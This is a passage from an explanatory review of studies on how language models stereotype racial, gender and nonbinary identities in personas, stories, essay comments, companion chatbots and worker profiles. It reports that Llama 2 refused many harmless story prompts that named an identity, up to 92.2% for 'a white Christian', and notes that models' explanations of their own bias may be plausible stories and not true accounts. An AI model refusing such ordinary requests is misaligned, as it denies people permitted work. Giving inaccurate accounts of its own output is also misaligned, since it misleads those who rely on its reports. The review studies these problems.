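Part of the exaggeration may come from one prompt, which asked the model to predict a person's answer from the profile alone. The best single guess is the same for everyone with the same profile, so even a model that always made the best guess would make each group look too uniform. The exaggeration also appeared when a different prompt asked for the probability of every possible answer, which suggests that asking for a single guess is not the only cause.

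### How differences can grow while variety shrinks

Chen and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of flattening, by which they mean blurring the differences between groups. If flattening means making the members of one group too alike, as it does here, then both can happen together. Suppose that 60% of Latine people and 40% of white people mention heritage when they describe themselves, and that a model turns these majorities into near certainties. (The numbers are invented.)

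| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Latine descriptions that mention heritage | 60% | 95% |
| White descriptions that mention heritage | 40% | 5% |
| Variation within groups | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Variation between groups | 0.01 | 0.2025 |
| Share of variation that race explains (η²) | 4% | 81% |

If the groups are equally large, half of all descriptions mention heritage in both columns, and the total variation is 0.25 in both. But the model has moved most of the variation from within the groups to between them, which someone who checked only the overall average would miss. Chen and colleagues' models showed the same pattern when asked for probabilities. They came close to Americans' overall distribution of answers but exaggerated the differences between groups.

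Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the loss of variety to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely output. This probably isn't the full explanation. If 60% of texts mention heritage, a model gets the best average score in this kind of training by giving heritage a probability of 60%, not 95%. Later training on human ratings could easily push a model toward safe, typical answers, and the researchers suspect this happened with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were especially uniform. But Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers removed moralizing answers from its training data, was also less varied than people.

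Turning majorities into near certainties can also hide a difference. If 30% of one group and 20% of another mention heritage, the model may leave it out for both. This process can't create a difference where none exists, so it doesn't explain the inkblot predictions. A better explanation for those is that models learn from what people write about groups, including false beliefs about how they differ.

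A marked word can therefore be both relevant and stereotyped. Nonbinary people may well mention gender more often than men do when they describe themselves, but a model that mentions it in nearly every nonbinary persona would still be exaggerating. None of these studies measured how often nonbinary people mention gender, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

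## What models write in stories and when no identity is given

Few people ask a chatbot to describe itself as an Asian woman. They are more likely to want a story, a companion or comments on an essay. If models use marked words mainly because a prompt asks about identity, those words should be rarer in these tasks, since identity matters less in most of them.

In their 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues made a first check for the pattern in fiction, using 30 stories for each of the fifteen groups. The words distinctive of unmarked groups either named the group or were neutral, such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian people featured martial arts, and "determined" and "dreams" were typical of stories about marked groups, especially women of color. Thirty stories per group are enough to show that the pattern can appear in fiction, but not to measure its strength.

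### Hardship in Haitian stories

Clervilsson and Guo (2026) found a similar theme in stories that the French model Mistral Medium wrote in Haitian Creole, in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*. Some prompts gave the main character a Haitian or French first name and stated the nationality. In one story, Wilson, a Haitian, washes with water from a container, then puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes. In another, Hugo, a Frenchman, wakes with a headache after a night of watching a dark film on his couch, and drinks a black coffee.

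The researchers had the model pick five adjectives from each story and used z-scores to find the most distinctive ones. For Haitian characters, these were "hardworking", "resilient", "generous" and "modest". For French characters, they were "melancholic", "sensitive", "reserved" and "methodical". The contrast was weaker when the prompt mentioned a dish or a band instead of a name. The adjectives for Haitian food included "greedy" and "desperate", while those for French food included "gourmet" and "delicate".

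Clervilsson and Guo conclude that French characters have a broader range of identities than Haitian characters. The adjective lists don't quite show this, since the melancholy Frenchman is also a cliché. The clearer difference is that the Haitian characters' good qualities usually appear alongside poverty. The same model wrote the stories and chose the adjectives, so it may have exaggerated this pattern.

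### Different comments on the same essay

Comments on a finished essay have much less room for a person's background than a story does. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B the same 600 essays by eighth graders, about either compulsory community service or a landform on Mars. The prompt asked for a teacher's comments, and some versions added a sentence such as "The student is Asian."

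The researchers then looked for marked words by comparing these comments with those for students described as white. The table shows some of the words that differed.

| Student described as | More common than for white students | Less common than for white students |
|---|---|---|
| Black | experience, stereotype, systemic, powerful, our | evidence, claim, grammar, unclear |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, argument, reasoning |
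| Asian | culture, respect, education, mindful | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |

GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that one student consider how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Students described as Black, Hispanic or Asian also got less advice about evidence and argument, which could hold back their writing even if the comments were kind.

Leaving aside very common words and words about the essay topics, the top twenty words for Black students made up 1.0% of the comments when the prompt didn't describe the student. They made up 2.9% when it described the student as Black, an increase of 180%. Some increase was inevitable, because Tan and colleagues had picked these words for being common in the comments for Black students. But describing the student as white also raised the words' share, by 34%. Mentioning any race seems to make these models write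 more about identity, though the effect is much larger for Black students.

These results are hard to explain by relevance, because a student's race has no bearing on whether an essay about Mars needs more evidence. But the prompt asked for comments that address "the student's needs", so the models may have treated race as one of those needs. When names were the only clue to race, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The study did not include nonbinary students or combine race with gender.

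### Companions with a race

*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that act as a friend or partner and have a stated race. The researchers had GPT-5 nano, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 9B answer two psychological questionnaires in the role of people of different races, incomes and ages. One measures aggression, scored from 29 to 145, and the other measures submissiveness, scored from 16 to 80.

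In all three models, Asian men scored 5 to 12 points higher than white men for submissiveness. For aggression, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men scored 21 to 33 points higher than white men in Ministral and 8 to 10 points higher in Qwen, but GPT-5 nano showed no reliable difference. The interactions between race and gender were mostly weak, and as a group they were significant only for aggression in Ministral.

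Average aggression scores varied most between models for white personas, ranging from 76 to 97. For Indigenous personas, they ranged only from 103 to 108. Ministral's large racial gaps therefore come mostly from its unusually low scores for white personas. Reporting only the gap between marked and unmarked groups would not show this.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people who use AI companions. Each participant chose a race for a companion and tried two versions of it, without knowing how they differed. One had instructions to bring up its race, and the other had instructions to have no race. Most participants preferred the second version, and one called the first version's references to race "forced". Some thought the version without a race played their chosen race better.

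Questionnaire answers may not reliably predict how a companion behaves in conversation, and the questionnaires covered only men and women. But the interviews suggest that people can want a companion of a particular race without wanting it to keep mentioning its race.

### When the prompt says only "someone"

If a prompt doesn't give an identity, the model either adds one or leaves it out. *We Don't Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2024) compared prompts about "someone" or "a person" with prompts about identities such as "a Muslim woman" or "a nonbinary person". It tested Llama 2 70B in English and GPT-SW3 in Swedish, both from 2023.

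When the prompt named no identity, the characters were usually white, straight, Christian and cisgender (not transgender), as far as the texts indicated. Llama 2's characters tended to be women, while GPT-SW3's tended to be men. Sarah and John were the most common names for both models, even though one was writing in Swedish.

The researchers also read the 25 English texts that their software linked most strongly to nonbinary people. A common theme was a trans person learning to accept themselves, often inspiring others. The texts rarely described anyone's looks, unlike GPT-4's 2023 personas. Models may therefore emphasize appearance only when asked to describe someone, but focus on gender identity in stories too. The evidence is thin, though, because only a fifth of these texts had a named main character described as nonbinary or trans.

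Llama 2 refused 3.9% of the prompts that named no identity. When the prompt named one, the rate ranged from 9.8% for "a man" to 92.2% for "a white Christian". Among prompts that combined race and gender, it refused those about white people more often than those about Black people. Devinney and colleagues suggest that people mention identities such as "white" so rarely that naming one draws attention to identity itself, a subject the model's training had discouraged.

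### Star students and struggling students

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) studied defaults on a much larger scale, using 500,000 short stories collected from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. None of the 100 prompts specified a race or gender. Half described characters with equal power, such as two partners going on a date. The other half gave one character more power, as when a star student mentors a struggling one.

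The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "mother", and counted characters called "they" as nonbinary. They inferred race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records that list the names and self-reported races of 27 million people. A name could count toward several races. For example, Maria was 72.3% Latine in the data, so each character named Maria added 0.723 to the number of Latine characters. The voter records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated those two groups from names on Wikipedia.

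They then calculated two ratios:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

subordination ratio = group's share of the less powerful characters / group's share of the more powerful characters

A representation ratio below 1 means that the models underrepresent a group relative to its size. If Latine people made up 20% of struggling students and 5% of star students, their subordination ratio would be 4.

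In stories without a power difference, 71% to 84% of characters were white, depending on the model and topic. The median representation ratio was 1.25 to 1.34 for white people and 0.22 to 0.66 for the other racial groups.

For nonbinary people it was about 0.1. Nonbinary characters made up less than 0.5% of characters in every model's stories except ChatGPT 3.5's, where they reached 3.9% in classroom stories. Most had names associated with white people, so nonbinary people of color were almost absent. The true figures could be lower, because "they" can also refer to someone whose gender the story never mentions, and Devinney and colleagues found that Llama 2 often used it this way. But the method also misses nonbinary characters called "he" or "she".

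In stories with unequal roles, nonbinary characters tended to have the weaker role, but most racial groups had too few nonbinary characters for a significant result. In all 32 of Llama 2's stories about money in which a nonbinary character called Alex had a partner, Alex depended on the partner. Across all the models, the woman depended on the man in 66% of stories about straight couples with unequal finances.

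In the best-known example, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude gave the name Juan to a struggling student 1,380 times and to a star student once. Across all five models, the totals were 2,213 and 12. Such extreme ratios are fragile, since a second star student called Juan would have halved Claude's. But more common names show the same direction. Maria was a struggling student 13,580 times and a star 364 times, while John was struggling 3,005 times and a star 5,239 times. There were exceptions. For example, PaLM 2 often called its star students Amari, a name associated with Black people.

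The prompts may have contributed to this. One is for a story about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", and the other examples of unequal roles also use "American" only for the more powerful character. This wording could lead a model to make the other character foreign. In one ChatGPT 4 story, the struggling student is Ahmed, who comes from Cairo and has trouble with English. A fairer test would describe both characters as American, or neither.

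### An audit that found too few white people

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, got nearly the opposite result for race. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, without specifying race or gender. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, or 1,000 from DeepSeek, and compared them with US labor statistics for 2023.

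On average, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high, and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Shieh and colleagues | van der Linden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five used in 2023 | GPT-4 and three newer models |
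| Task | Short story | Profile with a field for ethnicity |
| How they determined race | First name | Ethnicity stated by the model |
| Comparison | US population | Workers in the same occupation |

GPT-4 wrote too many white characters in the first study and too few in the second, so the difference can't be entirely due to newer models. The ethnicity field could easily matter more. A story about John doesn't have to mention his race, but a profile has to state one, and a model trained to show diversity may then avoid making the character white. Researchers could test this by giving the same model both prompts. Inferring race from first names can also miss diversity. An Asian American biologist called Emily would count as Asian in the audit but mostly as white in Shieh and colleagues' study.

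Comparing the models' profiles with labor statistics also exaggerates the shortage of white workers in the profiles. The statistics record Hispanic origin separately from race, so most Hispanic workers also count as white. The models could give more than one race, but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. A Hispanic cook might therefore count twice in the statistics but only once in the models' output. The four average differences add up to −11 points instead of roughly zero, which suggests that double counting accounts for about a third of the shortfall of white workers.

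A model can write more Hispanic characters without stereotyping less. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, and GPT-4 rarely produced Black workers except in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. The two studies agree that race affects which role a character gets.

The models also varied gender very little within an occupation. In the typical occupation, every DeepSeek or Mistral profile had the same gender. The models sometimes went against the stereotype. For example, all four made most chefs women, although only 23% of American chefs are women. Van der Linden and colleagues could not assess nonbinary workers because the labor statistics don't include them.

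### Why GPT-5 scored worse than GPT-4o

*When LLMs Imagine People* measures how closely a character's identity is tied to the rest of their profile. Models were prompted to write 20 "diverse user profiles" with name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. The analysis covers 10,000 profiles from each of twelve models. GPT-4o, from 2024, had the lowest average bias score, 0.68, while GPT-5, from 2025, scored 0.95.

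The score is based on Cramér's V, a standard measure of how strongly two sets of categories are associated:

V = √( χ² / (*n* × *m*) )

Here χ² measures how far the counts are from what they would be without any association, and *n* is the number of profiles. *m* is one less than the number of categories in whichever of the two sets has fewer.

Suppose a model describes 75 of 100 women as artists and 25 as engineers, and does the reverse for 100 men. Without an association, there would be 50 people in each of the four combinations. Each count differs from 50 by 25, so χ² is 4 × 25² / 50, or 50. V is then √(50/200), or 0.5, which researchers usually consider a large association. The study rescales V so that a large association scores about 1 however many categories there are, then averages the scores for 16 pairs of traits.

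Averaging the published scores separately for each kind of identity shows where the two models differ:

| Identity | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Ethnicity | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Gender | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Knowing a person's name, ethnicity or sexual orientation made GPT-5's profiles much more predictable, but knowing their gender hardly helped. Across the models, nonbinary characters had the narrowest range of occupations, and many worked in creative jobs or computing.

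A high score doesn't show that the associations are negative or false. Ethnicity and occupation are associated among real Americans too, and the study does not compare the models with a real population. A model could also score low and still use marked words, for example if it spread nonbinary people evenly across occupations but wrote mostly about their gender.

### Asking models to explain their own bias

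The same study also tried adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes and represent a diverse range of people. It produced no significant improvement. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tried giving models feedback about their own output. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, and repeated three steps for each of 25 groups of occupations:

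1. Ask the model for 24 stories about people in the occupation, each with an ethnicity and gender.
2. Show it how many characters belonged to each group and ask it to explain the result.
3. Ask for 24 new stories with equal numbers from each group, and include the explanation in the prompt.

For comparison, they also asked for equal numbers without including an explanation. The next table shows the share of occupations in which half the characters were women and half were men.

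| Model | Original prompt | Asked for balance | Asked for balance, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Only Claude did better with the explanation than with a simple request for balance. No model had much room to improve, since women made up about 51.5% of each model's characters to begin with.

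The results were better for combinations of gender and ethnicity. With the simple request, Claude's most common combination appeared at 1.8 times its target rate, and its least common at half. With the explanation, these figures improved to 1.3 and 0.7. GPT-4 Turbo's most common combination fell from 2.0 to 1.8 times its target, but its least common stayed at about 0.65.

It isn't clear that the explanations caused these gains. The prompt with the explanation also asked for a balance of genders "within each ethnicity", and the simple request did not. That extra instruction alone could have improved the combinations of gender and ethnicity. A model's explanation may also be a plausible story about numbers it has just seen, rather than an account of what caused them. Llama, for example, wrote that it might have reduced the number of white managers to correct a historical imbalance.

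The method mostly changes who appears in the stories, though it may also affect how the model describes them. The words Claude often used for Asian and Pacific Islander characters changed from words like "patient" and "explained" to words like "led" and "optimized". Dimgba and colleagues did not test whether identity-marking vocabulary became less common. They aimed for equal shares of four ethnic groups and two genders, so a set of 24 stories with no nonbinary characters could count as perfectly balanced.
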